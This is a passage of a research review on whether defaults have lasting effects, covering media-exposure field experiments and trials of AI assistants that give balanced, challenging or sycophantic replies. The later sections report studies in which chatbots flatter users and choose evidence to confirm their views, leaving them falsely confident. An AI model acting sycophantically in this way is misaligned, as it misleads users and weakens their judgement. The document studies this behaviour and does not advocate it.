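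Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues therefore followed individuals, though only for two days. In their first two experiments, they asked people to choose between a 7-minute questionnaire and a 12-minute one for the same pay. On the first day, half of the participants found the longer version preselected. On the second day, everyone made the choice again with nothing preselected. A third experiment used the same design with ten imaginary purchases in an online supermarket, where the default was one of the healthier products.

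| Experiment | Participants | Day 1: default group / control group | Day 2, no default: default group / control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer questionnaire | 1,077 | 57.2% / 50.9% | 51.4% / 45.6% |
| Longer questionnaire, repeated | 1,036 | 64.3% / 55.5% | 62.5% / 53.2% |
| Healthier food | 969 | 29.4% / 22.7% | 25.5% / 23.5% |

The percentages show how many people chose the longer questionnaire and, in the food experiment, how often people chose the healthier product used as the default. Almost all of the questionnaire effect remained a day later. The second-day difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in the first questionnaire experiment, but well within it in the repeat. In the food experiment, most of the effect disappeared, and what remained could easily be due to chance. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this. For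 example, the questionnaire involved one decision with real consequences, while the food experiment involved many hypothetical ones.

Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues suggest that people noticed what they had done on the first day and came to view it more favourably. In the second experiment, those who had chosen the longer questionnaire had a better opinion of long questionnaires. But although more people in the group with the default had chosen the longer questionnaire, that group's opinion of long questionnaires was no better than the control group's. People who already liked long questionnaires may have chosen them on both days. Others may have repeated their first answer to be consistent, without changing their attitude.

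The effect of a default seems to disappear when the second choice is different from the first. Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues review earlier experiments in which researchers removed the default and also changed the decision. In one, a default encouraged people to give money to charity but had no effect when the next round invited them to give to another participant instead. None of the defaults that had worked at first produced a similar change in the later choice, and in one case people compensated for their first choice by choosing in the opposite direction.

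The second gift was the same kind of act as the first, but Ines would have to go from reading the landlords' case to making it herself, in front of someone who disagrees. Roshan's employees put money aside for six months, and the closest equivalent for her would be to spend six months arguing the other side in her own words.

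## Field experiments that changed what information people meet

Unlike a pension default, an assistant's default affects what people read, as do a browser's homepage, a search engine, a news channel and a social media feed. Researchers have randomly changed each of these for real users and tracked the effects for weeks or months. These experiments come closer to Ines's six months than any research on retirement saving, but they measured reading, knowledge and opinion much better than habits of inquiry, and none recorded how people argue.

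### What people read and watch

For *The consequences of online partisan media*, Guess, Barberá and colleagues (2021) paid members of a national survey panel during the 2018 US midterm campaign to change their browser settings and the social media accounts they followed. The changes made them more likely to see either the left-leaning news site HuffPost or the right-leaning Fox News. The researchers asked a third of the participants to make Fox News their homepage for a month and another third to use HuffPost, according to the University of Illinois' *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust* (2021). Records of about 19 million web visits by the 1,037 participants show that the change in what they read lasted at least eight weeks. In Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021), Guess calls this "a classic nudge-like effect".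 Some participants may never have changed their homepage back, in which case their continued reading would not show that the effect outlasts the setting.

An experiment with search engines helps separate people who keep a new setting because they like it from people who forget about it. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) installed software in people's browsers to log their searches for two months. Of the 1,461 people who kept it to the end, 96% had been using Google. The researchers offered some of the Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone. Among those who switched, Bing's share of searches was 66% after a week and still 46% after two months. When asked why they were still using Bing, 38% said they wanted to, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

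The researchers offered other Google users money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks. They then asked these users to choose a search engine again and showed them how to set it, which removed most of the inertia. Of those who had switched, 33% chose to stay with Bing. Most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and more than half said they had got used to it. Only 1.2% of Google users who had not just spent two weeks with Bing picked it when given the same choice.

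Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, followed students at two Beijing universities for 18 months. They excluded students who already had a way around China's internet censorship, and randomly gave two-thirds of the remaining 1,476 a free subscription to a tool that unblocks foreign websites. Only 55% of the students given just the tool activated it, while 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Almost none of the students given just the tool used it to read foreign news.

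Some students also received four months of encouragement. For the first two months they got newsletters about foreign news sites, and their reading barely changed. They then got four quizzes, each worth $2.50, with answers on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Students began to visit the site, and they kept visiting after the payments stopped. Over the remaining year of the study, they spent 3.4 minutes a week more on it than students who had only received the tool. That increase was about a quarter of the 12.9 minutes a week that the newspaper's paying subscribers in the US averaged. When the free subscription ran out, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

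Television viewers' habits were harder to change permanently. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla told Picot, in an interview in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little of its more liberal rival CNN. They recruited 763 people and paid a random selection of them $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks in September 2020, typically for seven hours a week. The paid viewers did watch, answering an average of 12.4 out of 15 quiz questions about the programmes correctly. But Kalla told the Yale Alumni Magazine that most later returned to Fox.

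### What they know and believe

Knowledge depended on whether people kept reading. In the homepage experiment, participants knew more about recent events at first, but the gain did not last. The students Chen and Yang encouraged kept reading, and after 18 months they knew more about events that Chinese media had censored. The tests covered events that the newsletters and quizzes never mentioned, such as the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth.

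The CNN viewers learned what CNN reported. They were 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the US, and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, PoliSciData's summary of the version published in 2025, reports that viewers learned about the subjects CNN covered and became more moderate on them. If Ines's replies work the same way, she will learn the landlords' case on rent control but nothing more about the case against a new vaccine.

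Opinions proved harder to change. Guess and colleagues found little evidence that they changed at all. The CNN viewers became 7 points more likely to support voting by mail, and their ratings of Donald Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from cold to warm, but their votes did not change. Kalla says the later data are inconclusive, but many of the effects appear to have faded.

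The Beijing students changed more broadly. Chen and Yang ranked the students on a combined measure of knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and plans, and the tool and the encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th. But the students had the tool until just before the final survey, so the result describes people who could still read the material that had changed their minds.

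The longest-lasting effect in the homepage experiment was lower trust in the mainstream media. Both the left-leaning and right-leaning homepages had this effect, and it was still there up to a year later. The CNN viewers also became more doubtful, by 0.20 SD, that Fox would discuss something bad that Trump had done, although they thought no better of CNN. Ines might similarly think less of one-sided sources after 60 balanced replies, whether or not she could make the landlords' case herself.

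### How they search

These experiments show much more about where people look for information than about how they look for it. Allcott and colleagues recorded when people searched and what kind of result they clicked, but did not see the words people typed, so they could not tell whether anyone had started to phrase questions differently or to check one answer against another.

The researchers did test how people respond to worse results. For some of those paid to use Bing, the software secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page, putting the least relevant first. These people clicked on an ordinary result about 27% of the time instead of 34%, and their opinion of Bing improved much less than other people's did. Yet the researchers could not detect a drop in how much they used it. The best estimate was a fall of 3.4 percentage points in Bing's share, but a fall of up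 to nine points would also fit the data. This agrees with habit research, which predicts that if Ines's assistant starts giving one-sided answers, she may think less of them but keep asking.

The students in Chen and Yang's experiment came closest to changing their habits of inquiry. The encouraged students began to spend more time on Wikipedia, which nobody had paid them to visit. They also read the *New York Times* for longer in weeks when it carried more stories missing from the domestic press. In the week the Panama Papers news broke, shortly after the quizzes ended, their reading time was 157% above its average. *Breaching the Great Firewall* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that at the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, two months after the quizzes, encouraged students spent nine minutes on the site, compared with about two for students who only had the tool.

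Without being prompted or paid, these students were looking for something they knew their usual sources would leave out. They kept using the one good source they had found but did not take up any other foreign newspaper, which is a narrower change than learning to compare several sources.

### Switching a setting on and switching it off

During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta replaced the ranking algorithm in some Facebook and Instagram users' feeds with chronological order. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* recounts that the same collaboration also tried showing people fewer posts from like-minded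 sources and fewer reshared posts, and that neither changed attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, show why that does not follow. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 US users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend about seven weeks on one of its two feeds, chosen at random. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The algorithmic feed reorders these and adds posts from other accounts. Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure both the effect of switching the algorithm on and the effect of switching it off.

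Switching it on moved an index of opinions about policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, while switching it off moved the index by 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed people's party loyalties or their hostility towards the other party.

Suppose that switching an algorithm on shifts a new user's opinion by T, and that a fraction p of the shift remains after the algorithm is switched off. Switching it off for a long-standing user then changes opinion by −(1 − p)T. This is zero if the algorithm had no effect (T = 0) or if its effect was completely durable (p = 1), so an experiment that only switches the algorithm off cannot distinguish the two cases. On X, T was about 0.12 SD and opinion did not change when the algorithm was switched off, which suggests that p is close to 1, at least over seven weeks.

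A developer could run into the same problem. If it removed a multi-perspective default for half of its long-standing users and they went on arguing the same way as those who still had it, that could mean either that the default never affected how they argue or that its effect lasted after it was removed.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists they did not follow, and some people then followed those activists. At the end of the study, the researchers examined the chronological feed each participant had, or would have had on that setting. Posts from conservative accounts took up 9 percentage points more of that feed among people who had switched to the algorithm than among those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Switching back would therefore not have restored the first group's old feed.

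Nobody in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the evidence for persistence comes from comparing different kinds of user. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older and more educated on average. The results held when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but people who like to be in control might both choose a chronological feed and react differently to losing it. Followed accounts may also be only part of the explanation. People who switched the algorithm off saw considerably more posts from news outlets, but their opinions did not change.

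In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days, which changed how the users felt about the other party. The follow-up survey came the day after the experiment ended, too soon to show whether the change lasted.

### Do effects last only when people acquire something?

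Much of this would make sense if a setting's effects lasted when it led people to acquire something of their own, such as accounts they follow, a skill, or a newly discovered taste, and faded otherwise.

| What the researchers changed | What people may have acquired | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Paid quizzes on foreign news | Trust in one newspaper and a taste for it | Extra reading continued for a year |
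| Two paid weeks on Bing | A better opinion of Bing | A third chose to stay |
| X's algorithm switched on | Newly followed accounts | The chronological feed was altered too |
| Four paid weeks of CNN | Facts, but no liking for CNN | Most went back to Fox, and many effects seem to have faded |
| A partisan homepage | Nothing obvious | Knowledge faded, but distrust of the media lasted |

Most of the rows fit, but the experiments also differ in country, subject, payment and length, and any of these could be responsible. The search-engine experiment provides a fairer test, because Google users were randomly selected to get the offer to try Bing before making the same choice as the others. In the final week, Bing's share was 22% among those who got the offer, including the many who had turned it down, and 2.5% among those who did not. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse with 65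 Bing users. Those offered money to try Google used it no more than those who were simply asked to choose, presumably because they already knew what Google was like.

The claim that effects fade when people acquire nothing is weaker. Many people kept using Bing for two months because they had forgotten about the setting or couldn't be bothered to change it, and pension defaults last for the same reasons. Distrust of the media also lasted for up to a year, and it is hard to say what people had acquired other than the distrust itself. If every lasting change of mind counts as something acquired, the hypothesis is true by definition and predicts nothing.

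It also groups together things that would be of very different use to Ines. She keeps seeing posts from an account she follows, just as a forgotten homepage keeps opening, so a lasting effect on her opinions may only reflect continued exposure. At lunch she could rely only on a skill or an interest, and the best evidence that changing a setting can produce anything like that is the Beijing students' few minutes of voluntary reading a week. Ines might find the landlords' arguments more interesting than she expected and start reading a landlords' newsletter, but she has less reason to than the students had, because her assistant will fetch those arguments whenever she asks.

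### From feeds to conversations

These experiments changed which facts and sources people saw. A multi-perspective default also changes how the assistant puts an answer together, which has no real equivalent in a homepage or feed. The Fox viewers who watched CNN heard from both sides, but on separate channels that covered different events, and they had to notice for themselves what each one left out. That could teach them more than a reply in which the assistant has already made the comparison, or less, since many viewers may never have compared the two channels.

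Ines can also ask the assistant why landlords would stop making repairs, or tell it that it has misunderstood the proposal, and she may learn from defending her objection. Scrolling through a feed gives her no such practice. A feed experiment could therefore underestimate what a user who replies learns, while being a fair guide to someone who only reads the three perspectives.

The people in these studies also had an unusual reason to watch closely, because the researchers paid them by the hour and tested them on what they had seen. The researchers had to do this because viewers of partisan channels generally "don't want to watch alternatives", according to Broockman, as quoted by PolitiFact. An assistant can show opposing views to people who would never have agreed to watch CNN, but nobody tests them on what they have read.

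No researcher listened to the participants talk about politics. Chen and Yang came closest by testing students' roommates. When a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Some of what the students read evidently reached their roommates, but a quiz cannot show whether the roommates heard one side of an argument or both.

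## Single-session experiments on how an assistant replies

In a laboratory, researchers can keep the facts the same and vary only when or how an assistant replies. They can also score the arguments people write, which nobody did in the experiments on feeds and television. But most of these sessions last less than an hour. They show what one of Ines's 60 or so conversations might do to her reasoning, and few researchers checked whether any effect remained days later.

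### Thinking first, asking later

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 US adults to act as city councillors. A company that had contaminated the town's water was offering to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay on whether to accept the offer. They were randomly assigned both a time limit (10 or 30 minutes) and a period of access to a chatbot built on GPT-4o (the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it).

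To score myside bias, the researchers used a list of the valid arguments that the documents support. They counted how many of these each essay made for and against the offer, and took the difference. An essay with five arguments against and one in favour scores 4. An essay with three on each side scores 0, but so does an essay with no valid arguments, so the score is hard to interpret without the total number of arguments.

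| Chatbot access (30-minute groups) | Valid arguments | Myside bias score | Arguments for the less favoured side | Documents recalled, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.12 | 4.41 | 0.4 | 2.99 |
| Last 10 minutes | 5.25 | 3.42 | 0.9 | 2.56 |
| First 10 minutes | 4.56 | 3.79 | 0.4 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 4.42 | 3.34 | 0.5 | 2.03 |

The fourth column shows the average number of arguments for the side the writer favoured less. It is the total minus the bias score, divided by two, which assumes that every argument counts for one side or the other. People who got the chatbot late wrote about as many arguments as people who never had it, but included more than twice as many for the side they favoured less. People who had it throughout also scored lower on bias than people who never had it, mainly because they wrote fewer arguments for their own side.

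Early access seems to have limited people's own thinking. Among people who started without the chatbot, the 30-minute groups produced about two more arguments of their own (excluding any the chatbot also gave them) than the 10-minute groups. Among those with early access, the extra time added only 0.28 of an argument, even though they worked without the chatbot for 20 minutes. Under time pressure the pattern reversed, and people with early access wrote better essays than those who got the chatbot at the end.

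The late group's balance came largely from the chatbot's replies. Eight of the group's 48 members had written only arguments against the offer before the chatbot became available. They then added an average of 2.2 arguments in favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. One participant had asked only whether the city should accept or reject the offer, and got a list of pros and cons, much as Ines would. Zhi and colleagues did not ask anyone to argue a new case unaided, but they did test people's memory of the documents once the chatbot was no longer available. Those who had used it throughout remembered about a third less than those who never had it.

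Ines usually asks before she has worked anything out, so she is more like the people with early access. She might get more from the same three perspectives if she first wrote down what she thought.

### Lessons in one sitting

Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tried to change people's intellectual humility, the disposition to recognise that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision, and checked two weeks later whether the change had lasted. Half of their 400 US participants talked with GPT-4.1 in three four-minute stages. They explained humility in their own words, applied it to scenarios, and made up examples in which it helps or its absence does harm. The researchers instructed the chatbot to keep each turn to 20 to 40 words and ask one open question. The other half talked for the same length of time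 about healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

Everyone rated six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", from 1 to 7. Right after the conversation, the average rating had risen by 0.26 points in the humility group and 0.07 in the control group, a difference of 0.187. The difference was still 0.187 after 14 days. In total, 346 people completed all three surveys. By comparison, Mahjabin and Baten cite a week-long philosophy summer camp that produced no measurable gain in humility.

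A difference of 0.187 is slightly more than the change that would result if every participant raised one of the six answers by one step. The researchers report an effect size of 0.46 (Hedges' g), which matches the difference divided by the standard deviation of people's gains. Dividing by the standard deviation of their starting scores instead gives about 0.25. The gains were uneven. The researchers counted a person's improvement as reliable if it exceeded 0.78 points, which is more than measurement error would likely produce. Immediately after the conversation, 14.5% of the humility group had improved that much, compared with 4.5% of the control group.

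The main difficulty is that people learned from the conversation how a humble person would answer the questionnaire. The chatbot's instructions covered knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being open to opposing views and being willing to revise beliefs, and the questionnaire's six statements are about much the same things. With this hint, which the control group didn't get, participants could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find (a demand effect), and seeing the same statements two weeks later could have reminded them.

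Mahjabin and Baten reply that behaviour is hard to interpret too, since someone who stays polite in a disagreement may only dislike conflict. They also cite evidence that scores on such questionnaires correlate with behaviour such as seeking information. But they did not measure behaviour, so it is unknown whether people whose scores rose handled later disagreements differently. In any case, the conversation made participants produce something at every turn, so it was a lesson rather than an example of an assistant's default behaviour.

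*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) compared teaching people a way of reasoning with giving them an assistant. In this trial, run by researchers at Bocconi University in Milan and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, 1,053 first-year students wrote a short recommendation for getting more alumni to buy from the university's shop. Some had first played a game that taught them to explain why a cause leads to its effect and to state what would prove them wrong, while others had played a version without the teaching. Some students in each group could use ChatGPT.

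ChatGPT raised the scores graders gave by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from an estimated 2.09 without it. The training did not raise scores, but it increased how much students explained the mechanism behind their ideas (by about 0.55 SD) and how much they considered ways the ideas might fail (by about 0.85 SD). It also made their ideas more varied. ChatGPT on its own did not increase either kind of reasoning, although students had it open as they wrote. Students who had both the training and ChatGPT still used what they had been taught.

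The researchers had told the trained students to use the method, and the task came straight after the game, so using the method then is not evidence of a habit. They also randomised 13 whole classes instead of individual students, which makes chance differences between the groups more likely. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes the training and ChatGPT as complementary, but Asirvatham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether students learned anything lasting from ChatGPT.

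### How agreement produces certainty

Some assistants choose examples to suit what the user already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that this would mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence.

Suppose Ines suspects that rent caps make landlords neglect repairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, we consider only two possibilities, that repairs declined in 80% of the cities that capped rents or in 20%. Ines is 60% confident in the higher figure, so her odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The true figure is 20%.

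She asks the assistant for examples and updates her odds using Bayes' rule, multiplying them by how many times as likely each example is if she is right than if she is wrong. A city where repairs declined is four times as likely if she is right (80% against 20%), so she multiplies her odds by 4. When the example is a city where repairs held up, she divides them by 4.

An unbiased assistant picks five cities at random. A typical draw contains one city where repairs declined and four where they held up:

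1.5 × 4 ÷ 4⁴ ≈ 0.023

Her confidence drops to about 2%, and she is close to the truth. A sycophantic assistant picks cities as if her suspicion were correct, so a typical draw has four declines and one city where repairs held up:

1.5 × 4⁴ ÷ 4 = 96

Her confidence rises to 99%. Every city is real and her reasoning is sound, but she wrongly assumes that the assistant chose the cities without regard to her opinion.

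Batista and Griffiths also prove that such an assistant does not move a group towards the truth on average. Imagine 100 people who are all 60% confident in the higher figure. Suppose 60 of them tell the assistant that repairs usually decline, and 40 tell it that they usually hold up. After one example each, about 56 people will have heard of a decline and become 86% confident. The other 44 will have heard of a city where repairs held up and dropped to 27%. Most are now surer of the answer they lean towards, but the group's average confidence is still 60%.

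To test the idea, the researchers had 557 people play a game based on a classic experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Players saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence. A chatbot then gave them a new sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two".

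| How the chatbot (GPT-5.1) chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Sequences chosen to contradict a player's guess did not work significantly better than those chosen to confirm it. Players did best with sequences chosen at random, regardless of their guess. If that holds for politics, the benefit of a multi-perspective default would come from giving everyone the same perspectives, whatever they believe, and an assistant that always opposed the user would be a poor substitute. But this was a five-minute number puzzle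 with nothing at stake, and more people in the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating.

The model also assumes that people don't notice the sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest or how much money to share with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than people who had decided without a chat. Making the chatbot more sycophantic reduced this effect, but still did not drive people further apart than having no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected AI advice to drive people apart.

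Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and allow for it, but still learn from the facts and objections the chatbot includes. If Ines knew the assistant would pick cities to please her, she could ignore all five and stay at 60%. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less. Perhaps they had learned from experience to discount agreement, which would itself be a lasting change in how they treat information. But regular users may also differ in other ways.

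### Arguing back

Discounting what an assistant says is different from arguing with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote all the replies and always tried to change the participant's mind, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were more easily persuaded.

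In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many thought its position was fixed in advance. They apparently saw little point in arguing. When researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, or asked them to try to persuade it, participants argued more and the AI lost some of its advantage. Tomaino reports that the advantage also shrank when people read a message they couldn't answer.

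Other experiments have found that knowing they are dealing with AI makes little difference to people's responses. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which AI conversations weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not participants recognised their partner as an AI. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* also reports little evidence that persuasion depended on the AI's identity. The topics may explain the difference, since a chatbot can rebut a conspiracy theory's factual claims with evidence, while a preference for morning exercise is largely a matter of taste.

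If Tomaino is right, Ines may read the landlords' case calmly because she sees no point in disputing it with a machine. That could help her, because people who argue come up with more reasons for the view they already hold. But she also gets less practice at answering objections. And because she might hope to change her colleague's mind, her calm with the assistant may not carry over to their conversation at lunch.

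### What remains by the next task

Even a chatbot that recommends nothing can affect how people weigh a decision. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas. In one, someone had been offered a better job in another city, but their partner liked where they lived. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think but never suggest an answer. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

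On a questionnaire about values given straight afterwards, people who had talked to a chatbot put more weight on personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 SD. The difference came mainly from values such as achievement and power. It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI in the same session. That dilemma was also new, so the shift may have faded with time or may never have applied beyond the case people had discussed. Either explanation makes it less likely that Ines will carry a way of weighing things from rent control to vaccines.

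Changes in particular beliefs last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and it answered their evidence with counterevidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and Reason magazine reports that the effect lasted at least two months. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a five-minute chat with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements did so for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Both experiments changed people's conclusions rather than how they reasoned.

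### When balance misleads

A multi-perspective default could do harm if it presents a settled question as an open one, which journalism researchers call false balance. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read different news articles, some of which gave claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism. The scientific evidence shows no such link, but people who read a two-sided article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

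People may misjudge how much experts agree even when they are told the true balance of opinion. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people how many experts on a panel had taken each position on a series of economic questions. Some also read comments from an expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing questions on which the experts largely agreed from questions on which they were split.

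Pingree (2011), in *Effects of Unresolved Factual Disputes in the News on Epistemic Political Efficacy*, tested "he said, she said" reporting, which quotes opposing factual claims without checking either. People read news stories in which politicians contradicted each other about facts. They were less confident that they could work out what is true in politics when the reporter left the disputes unresolved than when the reporter settled them. If dozens of balanced replies had the same effect, Ines might stop trying to find out who is right. All of these experiments measured reactions to a single session of reading, so they don't show whether the effect would build up over months or wear off.

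The repairs example shows how balance can hide evidence. Suppose the assistant always describes one city where repairs declined and one where they held up. The first multiplies Ines's odds by 4 and the second divides them by 4, so she stays at 60% however often she asks. She avoids the false certainty that sycophancy produces, but she never learns that repairs held up in most cities. The score that Zhi and colleagues used has a similar flaw, because an essay with equal numbers of arguments on each side gets a perfect 0 even if the evidence strongly favours one side.

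Defenders of the default can answer that it applies only to contested questions, and that a good reply separates disputes about values from disputes about facts. Most economists think that rent caps reduce the supply of rented housing, and the assistant can tell Ines so plainly. Whether protecting current tenants is worth that reduction is a question of values, and she benefits from hearing several views on it. Some evidence suggests that readers accept this kind of help. Pingree, Brossard and McLeod (2014) found that when reporters settled factual disputes, readers formed more accurate beliefs and rated the news more highly.

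This reply depends on the assistant sorting the questions correctly, and the line between kinds of question is often unclear. Economists may agree that caps reduce supply and still disagree about how much, or about whether a particular city's exemptions would prevent the reduction. As Rahman and colleagues point out, a reply can also look balanced while dwelling on one consideration more than another, and a user can't easily tell when this happens.

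## Trials that varied the assistant's behaviour for weeks

A few research teams have given people an assistant for days or weeks and randomly varied its behaviour. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to Ines's case. The researchers assigned 1,364 US adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or no assistant, for three weeks.

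### Agreement, neutrality and challenge

Participants who were given an assistant had 12 conversations with it, about one every other day, on personal problems they picked from a list of 16. The researchers chose problems that involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreeing with the user could do some harm. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and kept no memory between conversations.

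The researchers instructed the sycophantic assistant to affirm the user's views and reasoning. They wanted the neutral assistant to stay impartial and present several perspectives. They gave it no instructions about taking sides, and had a second model remove any affirming language from its replies. The challenging assistant had the same instructions as the neutral one, plus a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions.

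| Outcome | Sycophantic group minus neutral group (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |

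People who had 12 impartial conversations were no humbler afterwards than people who had 12 flattering ones. If people learn a way of thinking from the replies they read, the impartial group should have been humbler. With roughly 340 people in each group, the result is hard to reconcile with a true difference much larger than 0.15 SD. The trial would probably have detected an effect as large as that of Mahjabin and Baten's 12-minute lesson in humility, which was about 0.25 SD.

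The neutral assistant may have been a weak version of a multi-perspective default, since the researchers created it mostly by removing praise, whereas Ines's assistant sets out three positions every time. The participants were also discussing their own lives, where they may care more about being understood than about hearing the other side. And the researchers measured humility with a survey, so someone could have begun to argue differently without scoring higher.

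A difference of 0.01 SD between two assistants could mean that neither affected humility, or that both raised or lowered it by about the same amount. Comparing them with the group that had no assistant could show which, because that group also answered the humility questions at the start and the end. However, Ibrahim and colleagues set out to isolate the effect of affirmation, so they compare the other groups with the sycophantic one. The main article gives no figure for the neutral or challenging group against people with no assistant, the most important comparison for Ines's case. They have published the data, so other researchers can calculate it. Even then, the group with no assistant did nothing between surveys, so a difference could come from spending three weeks thinking about one's problems rather than from the assistant's replies.

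Whether an assistant challenges people may matter more than whether it is neutral. After their conversations, people with the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. They found no such harm to perspective-taking in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, which used a neutral assistant for comparison. Some of the effects that researchers have attributed to flattery may therefore come from a lack of pushback, and an assistant that lists several views doesn't push back much either.

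### Where people turn for advice

The sycophantic assistant did affect one habit of inquiry, at least in people's stated intentions. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their assistant and to the people close to them. Both groups preferred close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. Feeling understood by the assistant statistically accounted for more than half of this difference, while feeling more certain did not help explain it.

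The difference appeared early and stayed about the same for three weeks. A habit should grow with repetition, so this looks more like an immediate liking for a pleasant assistant. The weekly question was also about the particular assistant each person had been using. Someone could rate it highly and still go back to her sister for advice after the study. The researchers did not follow participants after the final survey.

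The lower satisfaction with other people is harder to explain as just an opinion of the assistant. Participants in the sycophantic group rated their real-world interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent just as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an assistant that always seems to understand raises the standard by which users judge everyone else. If so, the way an assistant replies can change how people experience conversations with each other. Months of courteous summaries might make Ines's colleague seem more one-sided to her, but the trial found this effect for flattery and provides little evidence about the effect of balance.

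### Whether people would keep a balanced assistant

Ines can only learn from the default if she keeps using it. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with each of the three assistants, in random order and without labels. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, and the rest split fairly evenly between the other two.

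People who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity. People chose after only three turns of conversation with each assistant, so their preferences may not last.

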